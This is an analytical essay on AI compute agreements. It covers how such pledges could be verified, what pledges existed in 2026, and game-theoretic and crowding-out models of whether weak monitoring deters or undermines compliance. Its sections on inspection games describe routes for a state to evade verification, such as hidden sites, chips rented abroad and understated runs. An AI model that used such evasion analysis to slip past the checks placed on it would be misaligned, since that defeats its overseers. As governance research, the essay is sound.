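# Whether partial monitoring undermines voluntary compliance in AI compute agreements

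## What AI compute agreements promise and how they could be checked

An AI compute agreement is a promise by states or companies to limit, declare or redirect the computing power they use for artificial intelligence. Supporters hope these agreements could slow a race between rival developers, or at least let each rival see what the other is doing. Early checks would miss some violations, and a party caught in a violation might face few consequences. Do such weak checks lead the parties to comply more often, or do they weaken the willingness to comply that the parties already had?

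### Why the proposals single out compute

Compute is the computing power used to train or run an AI system. Training is the long first stage, in which a developer feeds a model enormous amounts of data and adjusts its internal numbers until it performs well. Running the finished model for users is a separate job that continues as long as the model is in service. People measure compute in chips, in chip-hours (one chip working for one hour) or in total arithmetic operations, usually counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) put the most powerful systems of that year at roughly 10^25 FLOP, a 1 followed by 25 zeros.

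Compute is physical, whereas anyone can copy data and algorithms, so a government can hardly count or confine them. *Verification of Frontier AI*, by the UN Scientific Advisory Board, a group of independent scientists, makes the case for focusing on compute. Training frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, takes huge computing resources, and the amount has roughly doubled every six months for a decade. Hardware on that scale fills large data centres, which outsiders can detect. Suppliers can withhold chips from a buyer, and engineers can measure what the chips are capable of. Few companies own enough chips to build a frontier model, and one manufacturer, TSMC, makes about 90% of the world's most advanced AI chips, so a checking system would need the cooperation of fairly few players.

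Negotiators worry about what a model can do, and compute is only a proxy for that. Two models trained with the same compute can differ a good deal in ability, and the Board judges that present techniques for reading a model's inner workings cannot reliably prove anything to another party. A fixed threshold also becomes outdated quickly. If compute keeps doubling every six months, the largest runs of 2026 use about sixteen times as much as the largest runs of 2024, and a threshold that once covered only the leaders now covers many of their followers too.

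### Three promises and three ways of checking them

Any promise of this kind is a compute pledge, whether or not it is legally binding. One type of pledge, a **cap**, limits either the compute used in a single training run or the capacity of a data centre. Wasil and colleagues focus their analysis on breaches of these two limits.

Under a **duty to declare**, parties may use any amount of compute but may not do so in secret. In the version that the Scientific Advisory Board describes, a developer would notify its government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and the company renting out the chips would confirm the notification before granting access to them. At first, the duty would cover only large training runs, to spare smaller developers. A government laboratory that owns its chips has no rental company to confirm its notification, so an agreement between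 states would need another source of confirmation.

A **reallocation** moves compute from one use to another. For example, a company might promise a fixed share of its chips to safety research. Wasil and colleagues mention the possibility of several states handing the most advanced work to a joint international project.

Some of these promises are easier to check than others. An inspector can check a cap on a data centre by counting its chips. To check a cap on a training run, or a declaration of a training run, the inspector must establish that a certain set of chips ran a single job, and for how long. To check a promise to reallocate compute, the inspector must know what the job was for.

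Verification is the process of judging whether a party keeps its promise, including weighing what monitoring finds. Wasil and colleagues describe ten verification methods and sort them by whose cooperation each one needs.

Some methods don't require the suspect's permission. Satellites can photograph construction and pick up the heat that chips give off. Analysts can estimate a site's computing capacity from the electricity it draws, since each operation uses energy. Customs and bank records can reveal large purchases of chips, and insiders can report what they have seen. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, already uses satellite images to evaluate what states tell it and to plan its visits.

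Other methods need the party's consent. Inspectors could visit data centres and chip factories, and at AI companies they could interview staff and audit the records of training runs. A visit shows how many chips a building holds but not what they were used for before the visit, so Wasil and colleagues think that inspectors looking for a forbidden training run would probably need chips that log their activity. Consent also carries a security risk, which the Board calls the "transparency-security tradeoff", because even the location or size of a computing site can reveal strategically sensitive information.

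The remaining methods, which are the least mature, rely on the chips themselves. A chip could report its location or send an alert when someone uses it for an unauthorised purpose. The Board expects that sophisticated on-chip checks would take a few years to develop and install on enough of the world's chips. Among the experts whose estimates it collected, the most optimistic thought a version fit for use between states would take two years and tens of millions of dollars, while others thought it impossible. The Board therefore suggests starting with simpler tools, such as self-reporting and cryptographic audit trails (records that a party cannot secretly alter).

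### What makes monitoring partial

An agreement made in the next few years would therefore rely on outside observation, declarations and perhaps some inspections. Such monitoring is partial, and it can miss some activity, give inaccurate results, or detect violations that lead to no consequences.

Coverage is the share of relevant activity that anyone looks at. A state can put a data centre underground and pump its heat into a lake, or its developers can rent chips in a country outside the agreement. Accuracy is the chance that a check, once made, reveals a violation that is there. Wasil and colleagues caution that energy readings may expose only large violations, because the conversion from electricity to operations is rough. Together these two gaps fix the detection probability:

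detection probability = chance of a check × chance that the check reveals the violation

Suppose, using invented numbers, that inspectors examine one training run in four and recognise six in ten of the violations they examine. The probability of detecting a given violation is then 0.25 × 0.6, or 15%. Wasil and colleagues recommend combining methods so that one catches what another misses. A second, independent method with the same 15% detection probability would raise the total to about 28%, since the chance that both miss a violation is 0.85 × 0.85, or about 72%. Real methods are seldom independent, though, which reduces the gain. For example, if satellites miss an undeclared site, inspectors won't know to ask to visit it.

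This formula does not cover the consequence gap. Monitoring can find a violation with certainty and still change little if nothing happens to the violator. Wasil and colleagues leave how states should respond to non-compliance to future research, and AI commitments mostly don't specify a response either, as the pledges of 2026 illustrate.

### What governments and companies had signed by December 2026

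The main AI pledges of autumn 2026 deal with safety procedures, incident reports and human control. None of them limits compute or requires signatories to declare how much they use.

The most specific agreement is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, also called the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which President Trump signed on 29 September 2026 with executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI in general.) *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of oversight. First, companies should monitor the capabilities and alignment of their models during training and deployment. Second, an internal team should test whether this monitoring works. Third, an independent external auditor or evaluator should assess the same controls.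 Fourth, an independent committee of the board of directors should receive the reports and make sure the company fixes the problems they identify.

That is a fair amount of checking, but it covers the company's safety controls, not the amount of compute. The president repeated his support for a rapid expansion of data centres on the day of the signing, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). The accord also sets no penalties and creates no new regulatory requirements. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, reported that the White House announced no enforcement mechanism. Trump himself described the accord as "morally binding".

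Deadlines followed in December. The companies are to have internal safety teams and outside evaluators in place by 31 December 2026, and internal controls and board committees by 31 January 2027. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, described the deadlines as binding but added that nobody knows what, if anything, will happen to a company that misses one. The accord also provides for outside auditors but attaches no known penalty to a bad audit.

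The Paris Call, or Paris Declaration, of 9 November 2026 has more signatories and looser terms. Two official copies list slightly different signatories. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six states, ten companies and four civil society organisations, and describes the declaration as open to further endorsements. A day later, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine companies and nine states, adding Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. Neither list includes the United States or China. Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, which had all joined the White House accord, are also missing from both.

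Under the Paris text, developers commit to disclose what their models can do and what risks they know of. They will support evaluation by qualified independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", a condition that leaves developers plenty of room to decline. They will also build ways to shut a model down, including during training, but the text does not specify when they must use them. Governments promise confidential channels for whistleblowers, the only provision that matches a method on Wasil and colleagues' list of outside checks. The text has no penalty clause, and the closest it comes is an acknowledgement that the law ought to clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage. The Canadian copy calls for urgent results in transparency, incident reporting and risk management. The Dutch copy adds "verification", but neither copy defines the word or attaches it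 to compute.

In early December several companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft, signed the Dumfries House Principles. The Ditchley Foundation, a nonprofit focused on UK-US relations, drafted the ten principles, which grew out of a meeting King Charles III held in Scotland. Developers promise to build models that are "safe, honest and transparent by design" and to keep humans in control of them. Environmental protection is one of the main goals and might eventually extend to data centres' electricity use. LaCasse's account includes no compute figure, form of inspection or penalty, and it is unclear whether the principles bind anyone.

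The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, have so far agreed on less than a compute agreement would require. On 20 September 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed to Chinese officials that each country notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bessent presented the idea as a communication channel rather than a treaty. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Axios, September 2026) reports that the US side announced an AI dialogue and an incident channel after the two presidents met later that month. An incident channel requires some candour between rivals, but it concerns what has already gone wrong, and a state can comply fully without revealing any of its data centres.

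The US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said that the September talks excluded export controls on AI chips and chip-making equipment, the subject that Beijing has most consistently wanted to reopen. Export controls restrict a rival's compute, but they are not a compute pledge, because one side imposes them without any promise from the other.

In November, at a summit in Shenzhen, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of major military decisions that involve AI. Neither side has explained how that would work (Udinmwen 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (Voice of America, November 2026) reported that the agreement appeared in no written statement after the talks. Nobody has proposed a way to check whether either side keeps it.

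### The reference case

No compute pledge between states exists, so the example here is hypothetical. Two rival states, A and B, each pledge to declare every AI training run above an agreed size before it begins, whether a government laboratory or a private company runs it. A state violates the pledge if it hides a run above that size or declares it as smaller than it is. Inspectors can check only some runs, because they have access to only some data centres, their instruments sometimes give wrong readings, and satellites may miss undeclared sites. There is no automatic penalty. A state that catches the other cheating can protest, publish the evidence, hide its own runs in return or leave the agreement.

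The case stays close to the notification scheme that the Scientific Advisory Board considers technically feasible, and it asks for less than a cap would, because a state may train whatever it likes as long as it reports it. A state could still gain by breaking the pledge, since declaring a run would show a rival how fast it is moving. It will therefore declare some runs only because it fears detection. It would declare others anyway, out of obligation, for the sake of its reputation, or because it trusts the other side to do likewise. Voluntary compliance means keeping a promise for reasons like these last three when breaking it would bring a gain.

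Theories differ on whether adding partial monitoring to an unmonitored pledge between A and B can reduce compliance. In deterrence models, each state weighs the gain from hiding a run against the loss if caught, multiplied by the probability of detection. A higher probability makes hiding less attractive, so partial monitoring either improves compliance or, where it is too weak to matter, leaves it unchanged. In models of motivation and signalling, a check also affects why a state complies. B may read A's demand for inspections as a sign that A expects it to cheat, or B's officials may stop treating declaration as a duty and start treating it as a gamble with known odds. Economists call the resulting fall in voluntary compliance crowding out, and they call a rise caused by checks crowding in. If a weak check crowds out more compliance than the fear of detection adds, the two states will hide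 more runs than they would have with no monitoring.

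## Deterrence models: how much checking makes cheating unprofitable

The deterrence view of monitoring comes from the economics of crime. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first appeared in 1968, assumed that a person commits an offence when its expected benefit exceeds what the same time and effort would bring elsewhere. On this view offenders need not have unusual motives, only different costs and benefits. Becker wrote the expected benefit as

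expected utility = p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

Here Y is the income from the offence, p the probability of conviction and f the money value of the punishment. U converts income into utility, economists' measure of how much a person values an outcome. Raising either p or f lowers the total, so either change should reduce offences.

People with judicial experience in Becker's time often said that offenders fear the probability of conviction more than the severity of the sentence. In Becker's model, this is true only of people who like risk. People who dislike risk respond more to severity than to probability, and risk-neutral people, who care only about the average outcome, respond equally to both. If offenders are risk-neutral, the cheapest policy is to catch very few of them and impose enormous fines on those few, because policing costs money and fining does not. Rival states cannot use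 this policy on each other because neither can impose an enormous fine on the other.

Allingham and Sandmo applied the same reasoning to tax in 1972. *An Evasive Topic*, a later review of this literature, describes their model as a choice under uncertainty by a taxpayer who dislikes risk. The taxpayer decides whether to hide income and how much. Suppose the tax rate is 30% and an audited taxpayer pays 60% on each hidden euro. Hiding a euro saves 30 cents in tax but costs 60 cents if an audit finds it, so hiding pays on average whenever the chance of an audit is below 50%. Below that level, a cautious taxpayer hides some income but perhaps not all, because every further euro adds risk. A state that understates the size of a training run makes the same kind of choice. The model also implies that everyone cheats at least a little when hiding pays on average, and the review considers other assumptions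 about taxpayers' preferences that could explain why some never cheat.

### The deterrence threshold

In the reference case, state B must decide whether to hide a training run from state A. B gains G if the run stays hidden and loses S, relative to compliance, if A finds it. Here p stands for the chance of a check and d for its accuracy, so the detection probability is pd. On average, hiding the run brings B

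(1 − pd) × G − pd × S

and declaring it brings zero. Hiding therefore stops paying once pd reaches G/(G + S), which is the deterrence threshold. *Timely inspection and deterrence* (2001) applies the same test to formal agreements: inspections deter when illegal behaviour has a lower expected gain than legal behaviour.

With invented values of G = 10 and S = 40, the threshold is 10/50, or 0.2. B then has an 80% chance of gaining 10 and a 20% chance of losing 40, so its expected gain is zero. If a check detects a violation half the time, A must check 40% of runs to reach the threshold. If a check detects a violation only 15% of the time, A cannot reach the threshold even by checking every run, and B still gains 2.5 on average by hiding one. These figures change greatly with the loss B expects if caught, as the table shows for a fixed gain of 10.

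| Loss if caught (S) | Deterrence threshold | Share of runs to check if a check finds 50% of violations | Share of runs to check if a check finds 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 100% | impossible |
| 40 | 20% | 40% | impossible |
| 90 | 10% | 20% | 67% |
| 190 | 5% | 10% | 33% |

A 20% threshold is far below the near-certainty that people often expect of verification. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, calculated how many chips inspectors would need to sample for a 90% chance of detecting a serious violation. Baker assumed a world stock of 2.5 billion chips and a violation that uses between 10,000 and 100,000 of them for a year. Inspectors would have to examine between 58,000 and 580,000 chips a year, with the larger sample needed for the smaller violation. By the same arithmetic, a 20% chance of detection requires about a tenth as many,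 between 5,600 and 56,000. The smaller sample is enough only if inspectors can sample from every chip, including those in undeclared sites, and can tell what each chip has been doing.

B will also look for the least watched route. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) puts the detection probability of a whole regime at roughly that of its weakest part, because a rational cheater chooses the route with the lowest risk. If understating a declared run carries a 40% risk of detection, running it at a hidden site 10%, and running it on chips rented abroad 5%, B faces a risk of 5%, and better inspections at declared data centres would not change that. The rule is approximate because the safest route may be too expensive to use, and a state could split a violation into small pieces across several routes.

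### When the inspector also chooses

So far p has been fixed, but A has to pay for its checks and may decide they aren't worth the money. Game theorists call this situation the inspection game. Let c be the cost of a check and D the damage that A averts by detecting a violation. If A never checks, B hides every run, so A should start checking. If A checks every run accurately, B declares them all, so A should stop paying for checks. No pair of fixed choices is therefore stable. In the only equilibrium, where neither side gains by changing its behaviour alone, both sides act at random, each at a rate that leaves the other indifferent between its options.

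A is indifferent when the expected benefit of a check equals its cost. If v is the share of runs that B hides, this happens when v × d × D = c, so

violation rate = c/(dD)

With c = 1, D = 20 and perfectly accurate checks (d = 1), B hides 5% of its runs. If checks find only half of violations, B hides 10%. B is indifferent between complying and cheating when the detection probability equals the threshold of 0.2, so A checks 20% of runs when checks are perfectly accurate and 40% when they find half of violations. Halving the accuracy of checks therefore doubles both the share of runs checked and the share hidden. Wittman (1989), in *Arms Control Verification and Other Games Involving Imperfect Detection*, called it a paradox of arms control that the parties use verification technology less often as it improves.

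The penalty S does not appear in the formula for the violation rate. Tsebelis (1989) concluded in *The Abuse of Probability in Political Analysis* that a harsher penalty changes how often the police enforce the law, but not how often people commit crimes. In the example, raising S from 40 to 90 lowers A's checking rate from 20% to 10%, but B still hides 5% of its runs. The harsher penalty at first deters B from hiding as many runs. A's checks then find less, so A checks less often, until hiding is as attractive as before.

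Tsebelis called the opposite view the Robinson Crusoe fallacy. Someone deciding whether to go out without an umbrella can treat the chance of rain as given, but a driver deciding whether to speed can't treat the police the same way, because they react to what drivers do. In *Penalty and Crime* (1993), Tsebelis obtained the same result from two further models, one in which each side is unsure of the other's payoffs and one in which both have more options.

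Critics have raised several objections to the result. Chiarini and Marzano (2016), in *Is the Severity of the Penalty an Effective Deterrent?*, object that Tsebelis treats the two sides' payoffs as independent. In their tax example the revenue agency collects the fine, so a bigger fine makes audits more profitable as well as evasion more costly. Suppose the tax due is 100 and an audit costs 10. If a caught evader pays the tax plus an equal fine, taxpayers evade 5% of the time in equilibrium. If the fine is three times the tax, they evade 2.5% of the time, even though the agency audits half as often. The objection is strong for tax but weaker for the reference case, because A earns nothing when it protests or leaves the agreement and may lose something. Tsebelis's assumption of separate payoffs therefore fits a compute pledge fairly well.

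Chiarini and Marzano also doubt that people randomise as the theory requires. Each side is indifferent between its options at the equilibrium, so neither has a reason to mix them in exactly the right proportions. The standard answer, from the game theorist John Harsanyi, is that each player has small private reasons that tip its choice on a given day, so its behaviour looks random to an opponent who cannot see them.

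The prediction also did poorly in the laboratory. Rauhut and Junker (2009), in *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*, had 196 people play an inspection game for 30 rounds. Some could steal 5 points from another player, who lost 10. Others could pay 5 points to inspect a player and earned 10 for catching a thief. In theory, theft should occur half the time whatever the penalty, and raising the penalty from 6 to 25 points should cut inspections from 83% to 20%. Inspections fell by less than predicted, and theft also fell. Rauhut and Junker conclude that people do not reason far enough about their opponent's incentives for the drop in inspections to cancel the deterrent effect of a higher penalty. The participants were strangers playing for small sums, and it is unclear whether a government with a staff of analysts would behave more like them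 or more like the theory.

For treaties, the inspector's commitment to keep checking probably matters most. Tsebelis's inspector cuts back whenever checks stop finding anything. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) surveys models in which the inspector announces a strategy in advance and is bound by it. If A binds itself to check slightly more than 20% of runs with perfect accuracy, B does better by declaring every run, and the violation rate falls from 5% to zero. Harsher penalties then help again, because they let A commit to fewer checks without inviting more violations. Commitment is politically difficult because A must keep paying for inspections that find nothing. A standing inspectorate with its own budget and a quota of visits written into the treaty would make it harder for A to back out.

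*Recursive inspection games* (von Stengel 2016) analyses an inspector who must spread a limited number of inspections over a longer series of periods. If the inspector commits to a random schedule, the other side acts legally as long as inspections remain. But under an annual quota, once B has counted the last permitted visit, nothing deters it until the next year begins, so A has reason to hold one visit in reserve.

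### Why weak monitoring is at worst useless in these models

In the basic model, B gets zero from declaring a run, however closely A watches. Each extra percentage point of detection probability lowers B's expected gain from hiding a run by (G + S)/100, or half a unit in the example. More monitoring can therefore only strengthen B's incentive to comply, but below the threshold B still hides the run. A detection probability of 15% cuts the expected gain from 10 to 2.5, which is still more than B gets from declaring.

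If runs differ in value, weak monitoring deters only some violations. Suppose B has three runs whose secrecy is worth 2, 10 and 40, and loses 40 if caught hiding any of them. Deterring B from hiding them takes detection probabilities of about 5%, 20% and 50%, respectively. At 15%, B would declare only the least valuable run, which is probably the one that worries A least.

The inspection game leads to the same conclusion. Without checks, B hides every run. If checks find half of violations, B hides 10% of runs. If they find 15%, B still hides every run, because the formula c/(dD) applies only when checking every run could reach the threshold. A would still check every run, since each check costs 1 and averts damage of 3 on average. These checks would catch 15% of the hidden runs but deter none, so compliance would be no worse than without checks.

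This reassuring result depends on the models' assumption that an unmonitored party breaks every promise it would gain by breaking. Under that assumption, there is no voluntary compliance for monitoring to undermine.

Even in theory, new monitoring deters cheating only if it raises the detection probability that B perceives. Before any inspections, B might overestimate what A's satellites and informants can detect. If inspectors then visit a site and miss an obvious violation, B learns that the risk is lower than it feared. Lederman (2018), in *Does Enforcement Reduce Voluntary Tax Compliance?*, uses this reasoning to explain why some taxpayers pay less after an audit that clears them. A could also lower the perceived risk by cutting back on intelligence once formal inspections begin. In both cases, B complies less because it sees a lower chance of detection, as Becker's model predicts.

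### Assumptions that a compute pledge strains

Deterrence models usually leave out any wish to comply for its own sake. Becker's equation for the number of offences does include a catch-all variable that covers a person's willingness to break the law, and he noted that education might make people more law-abiding. The detection threshold can include the wish to comply too. Suppose that breaking its word would harm B by 4 units, through lost self-respect or domestic embarrassment, whether or not A finds out. Hiding a run then stops being worthwhile at a detection probability of (10 − 4)/50, or 12%, so monitoring that reaches 15% is enough. Becker treats willingness to break the law as a separate influence that does not shift when the police make more arrests. Theories of crowding out hold that checking can change it, and much of the disagreement between the two camps is about whether it does.

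The model also assumes that everyone knows the stakes, but A has to guess what secrecy is worth to B. *Treaty Verification with an Uncertain Partner* (Weissenberger, 1991) discusses this kind of uncertainty and mentions an approach that maximises "excess deterrence", the margin by which the other side prefers to comply. If A believes G could be 10 or 40, a detection probability of 20% is enough for the lower value, but A needs 50% to deter cheating in both cases. B may be just as unsure about S, since the pledge names no penalty.

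Deterrence also requires that someone be willing to punish violations. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of verification and enforcement mechanisms for AI agreements, covers how to detect a violation but leaves open what response would deter one. Ambiguous evidence makes it harder to respond. Suppose B hides one run in ten, and A's checks flag half of the hidden runs but also 5% of the honest ones. Only about 53% of the alarms are then correct, and few governments would abandon a useful agreement on those odds. *Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence* points out that a more reliable system doesn't necessarily remove the doubt, because it gives A more reason both to trust an alarm and to think that B has been complying. A system can therefore deter well and still produce evidence that is hard to act on.

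Penalties from outside the agreement might help deter cheating. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that the United States should be ready to threaten trade restrictions to bring China into a mutual deal on the pace of AI. Once a deal was signed, the same threat could in principle make cheating less profitable, provided that the United States was willing to bear its share of the economic damage.

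Finally, the models treat a state as a single decision-maker. A laboratory director might gain prestige and funding from a secret run while the foreign ministry deals with the consequences. If the director gets the whole gain of 10 but bears only a quarter of the loss of 40, the director's threshold is 10/(10 + 10), or 50%. Monitoring that deters the government could then fail to deter the director, unless the government punishes directors who cheat. A would have to judge whether B's domestic enforcement works, a problem that *How to Catch a GPU* also sets aside.

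### When the only penalty is that the other side quits

If no court or outside power will punish B, the loss S must come from losing the agreement's future benefits. Suppose the pledge is worth 5 units a year more to B than having no pledge, and B expects it to last another ten years. If A discovers a hidden run and leaves, B keeps the 10 units it gained from the run but loses 50 units of future benefit. The net loss is 40, the same as in the reference case, so the threshold is again 20%. If B expects only five more years, the future benefit is worth 25 and the threshold rises to 40%. With two years left, the future benefit is worth 10, the same as the gain from cheating, and only certain detection would remove the temptation.

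A fixed end date makes cheating harder to deter. In the final year B has no future benefits to lose, so it cheats. A expects this, so there is no future cooperation to protect in the year before either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier year. An agreement without a fixed end date avoids this problem as long as both sides think it likely enough to continue.

If A quits, it also loses its own benefits from the agreement, so B may bet that A will protest but stay. B has even more reason to cheat if one hidden training run could bring a lasting advantage. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) therefore compares AI agreements by how much each would raise the first defector's chance of winning the race. A duty to declare training runs would probably raise that chance only a little, because B may train whatever it likes and gains only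 secrecy by cheating. But an agreement that requires so little may also be worth little to B, and then losing it would be a mild punishment.

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models two countries that agree to pause frontier AI development. The only penalty for a secret advance is that the other country restarts its own programme. In Gan's illustrative numbers, each country receives 2.5 if both pause, 3.2 if it advances secretly and the other does not respond, and 1.0 if both race. Cheating therefore gains 0.7 if it succeeds and loses 1.5 if the other side finds out in time, so it becomes unprofitable on average once the chance of timely detection exceeds 0.7/2.2, or about 32%. At that level, about 68% of secret advances would still succeed. A government that wants to make a breakout unlikely as well as unprofitable would have to monitor much more.

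Detection must also come early enough for a response. In Gan's model, the follower begins six months behind and would need twelve months to catch a leader that has stopped. A 32% chance of discovery within that window requires monitoring that would find a secret programme after about 31 months on average, which is not very demanding. The window shrinks during the pause because the number of chips keeps growing and a secret programme can use all of them. Twelve months into the pause the follower could catch up in 8.6 months, and 24 months in, it could do so in 5.7. More monitoring is therefore needed as the pause continues, and in the main example it costs more than the countries gain by cooperating after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this limit to 31.8 months, and doubling it prevents the agreement from starting. If the follower had as much compute as the leader but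 was still six months behind, it would catch up in 4.4 months, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

Both countries in this model agree on the level of monitoring and pay for it in advance. Neither can save money later by skipping checks, so Tsebelis's steady rate of violations does not arise. Gan's result depends on the threat to restart being credible. It is credible in the main example, where racing is worth 1.0 to a country whose rival has broken out and waiting is worth only 0.6. Gan also tried a much more pessimistic assumption, that a race begun at the start of the pause has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe. The leader would then rather keep waiting than race in response to a breakout, so no amount of monitoring deters one until about six months of safety research have made racing less dangerous.

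Gan chose the payoffs for illustration, so the dates are not forecasts. The shrinking window depends less on those choices, because it follows from the growth of compute during the pause. A compute pledge that relies on the threat of quitting could therefore begin with enough monitoring and later have too little, even if the inspectors' methods never got worse.

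## Motivation and signalling models: why weak checking could backfire

Deterrence models can treat B's wish to keep its word as a reason not to cheat that stays the same however closely A watches. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes (2012), in *Economic Incentives and Social Preferences*, call this the separability assumption, under which material incentives and moral motives each add to a person's reasons for acting and neither changes the other. Theories of crowding out drop this assumption.

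Suppose B has moral qualms about breaking its word and would do so only for a gain of more than 12 units. Hiding a run is worth 10, so without monitoring B declares every run. A then introduces inspections with a 5% chance of detection, which lower the expected gain from hiding to 7.5. If B's threshold stays at 12, it still declares everything. If the inspections lower the threshold to 6, B starts hiding runs, even though hiding has become riskier.

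Economists and psychologists offer four explanations for why weak checking could reduce B's compliance. B may feel distrusted, conclude that others are cheating, start to treat the pledge as a gamble, or resent the interference.

### A sign of distrust

When one party to a compute agreement demands inspections, the other may take this as a sign of distrust. In 1993 the economist Bruno Frey described monitoring at work as a rival to trust and loyalty. An employee who works hard partly to deserve a manager's trust has less reason to do so after learning that the manager doesn't trust them.

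*Pride and Prejudice* (Ellingsen and Johannesson, 2008) models people who want esteem and value it more from some audiences than from others. When a manager relies on control systems or bonuses, employees conclude that the manager isn't worth impressing and stop working for the manager's good opinion. On this account, A's inspections do harm only if A's respect was helping to keep B honest. A government that declares its training runs to impress neutral states or its own voters would keep declaring them.

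Bénabou and Tirole (2003), in *Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivation*, ask when a check or reward reveals information to the person subject to it. Their model has a principal, such as an employer or a parent, who knows something the agent does not, for example how hard a task is. The principal chooses a policy, which might be a reward, close surveillance or autonomy for the agent. The policy has a cost and a direct effect on effort, but the agent also infers why someone with the principal's knowledge would choose it. A child whose parents pay her for each book she reads may conclude that reading is dull.

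Crowding out requires two conditions in this model. The principal must know something the agent doesn't that affects the agent's choice, and must be more inclined to use incentives when that information is bad. If principals gave incentives mainly to the agents they rated most highly, incentives would raise motivation.

Both conditions could hold for a compute pledge. Suppose A leads in AI and knows from its own laboratories how much a secret run is worth. If A insists on strict inspections, B may infer that secrecy is worth 15 rather than 10, which would raise B's deterrence threshold from 20% to 15/55, or about 27%. But if A asks all its partners for identical inspections, B can infer little about itself from the request.

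### News about everyone else

Sliwka (2007), in *Trust as a Signal of a Social Norm and the Hidden Costs*, doubts that personal distrust explains a well-known laboratory experiment on control. The participants were anonymous, so imposing a minimum effort on a partner could only show what someone thought of people in general, not of that partner. This objection is weaker for treaties, because states know whom they are dealing with, but Sliwka's alternative explanation is still important.

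One argument that weak checking could backfire rests on conditional cooperation, the willingness to keep a promise as long as one expects others to keep theirs. In Sliwka's model, some workers are always fair to their employer, some are always selfish, and the rest are conformists, who behave like whichever of the other two groups they believe is larger. The manager knows from dealing with earlier employees how many of them were fair. Control protects the manager against selfish workers, but it also shows the conformists that the manager expects selfishness.

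Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fair worker brings the manager 10 with or without control, while a selfish worker brings 4 with control and nothing without it. Among workers who are not conformists, 80% are fair in a good workforce and 30% in a bad one. If conformists make up less than about 12% of all workers, even the manager of a good workforce prefers control, because too few people would respond to a show of trust. Above about 32%, the manager of a bad workforce would also gain by pretending to trust the workers, so forgoing control would not show that the workforce is good. Between these limits, only the manager of a good workforce forgoes control. Conformists can then infer the type of workforce from the manager's choice, and they act fairly when trusted and selfishly when controlled.

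Control can have the opposite effect if workers are free to quit and conformists copy only their colleagues. If control drives away mostly selfish workers, fair ones become the majority among those who stay, and the conformists copy them. By the same logic, a treaty with inspections might discourage governments that plan to cheat from joining and leave the other members more confident in one another.

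News of this kind matters most when people must cooperate with each other and not only with whoever checks them. That is the setting of van der Weele (2007), in *The Signalling Power of Sanctions in Collective Action Problems*. A government knows how many citizens are egoists and how many are conditional cooperators, but the citizens don't. Two citizens, paired at random, then decide whether to cooperate. Let g be the expected sanction for failing to, measured so that g = 1 forces even an egoist to cooperate. A conditional cooperator cooperates when

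chance that the other cooperates ≥ 1 − g

Sanctions are costly, so the government imposes the full sanction only when egoists are common, and citizens who see it can infer that they are. Suppose the government does this whenever fewer than 60% of citizens are conditional cooperators. Before any announcement, a conditional cooperator puts the chance of meeting another one at 67%. That estimate drops to 40% after a full sanction and rises to 82% after a low sanction of about 0.18, which is just enough for conditional cooperators to cooperate. The published version, *The Signaling Power of Sanctions in Social Dilemmas* (2012), argues that low sanctions can be the best policy because they signal that there are few defectors.

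In this model, raising sanctions lowers trust but not compliance, because the full sanction forces everyone to cooperate. Van der Weele adds, however, that if people think they can get away with cheating, for instance because monitoring is imperfect, the sanction still lowers trust but no longer forces cooperation. Suppose citizens see the full sanction but expect it to reach only half of offenders, so that g is really 0.5. A conditional cooperator who sees a 40% chance that the other person will cooperate needs a sanction of at least 0.6, and therefore defects. The harsh rule then achieves less than the mild one.

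This mechanism changes what people believe about others, not what they value, so Bowles and Polanía-Reyes leave it out of their classification. It should therefore carry over to governments more easily than explanations that rely on individual psychology, such as hurt feelings. In a pledge between only two states, though, B has few others to learn about. The mechanism fits a wider agreement better, where members guess at what an inspectorate with access to everyone's records has found when it tightens its rules. Sliwka expects the effect to be weaker where people can observe one another, so an inspectorate that published compliance figures would leave members less to guess.

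### From obligation to calculation

An incentive can also change what kind of situation people think they are in. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes open with the economist Thomas Schelling's memory of working in the Executive Office of the US President in the early 1950s. Friday meetings often ran late and resumed on Saturday morning, and nobody objected, because the staff felt that they and their work were important. After the president ordered overtime pay for Saturday work, the Saturday meetings almost disappeared. The pay may have made Saturday work seem like extra hours rather than a mark of importance. Another possible explanation is that the chairmen stopped calling meetings that now cost money.

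People apply different standards to a favour, an order and a purchase, and a fine or fee can make an act seem like a purchase. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes call the result moral disengagement, in which people judge the act by what they gain from it instead of by whether it is right. This can happen without anyone revealing an opinion, even when the incentive comes from someone with no stake in the outcome.

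In the reference case, B's foreign ministry might treat declaration as a duty and not calculate whether to comply. Once the inspections have a known detection rate, an official can multiply 5% by 50, subtract the result from 10 and report that B would gain by hiding a run. The same calculation would have favoured hiding even more before the inspections, but it would not have seemed the right way to decide.

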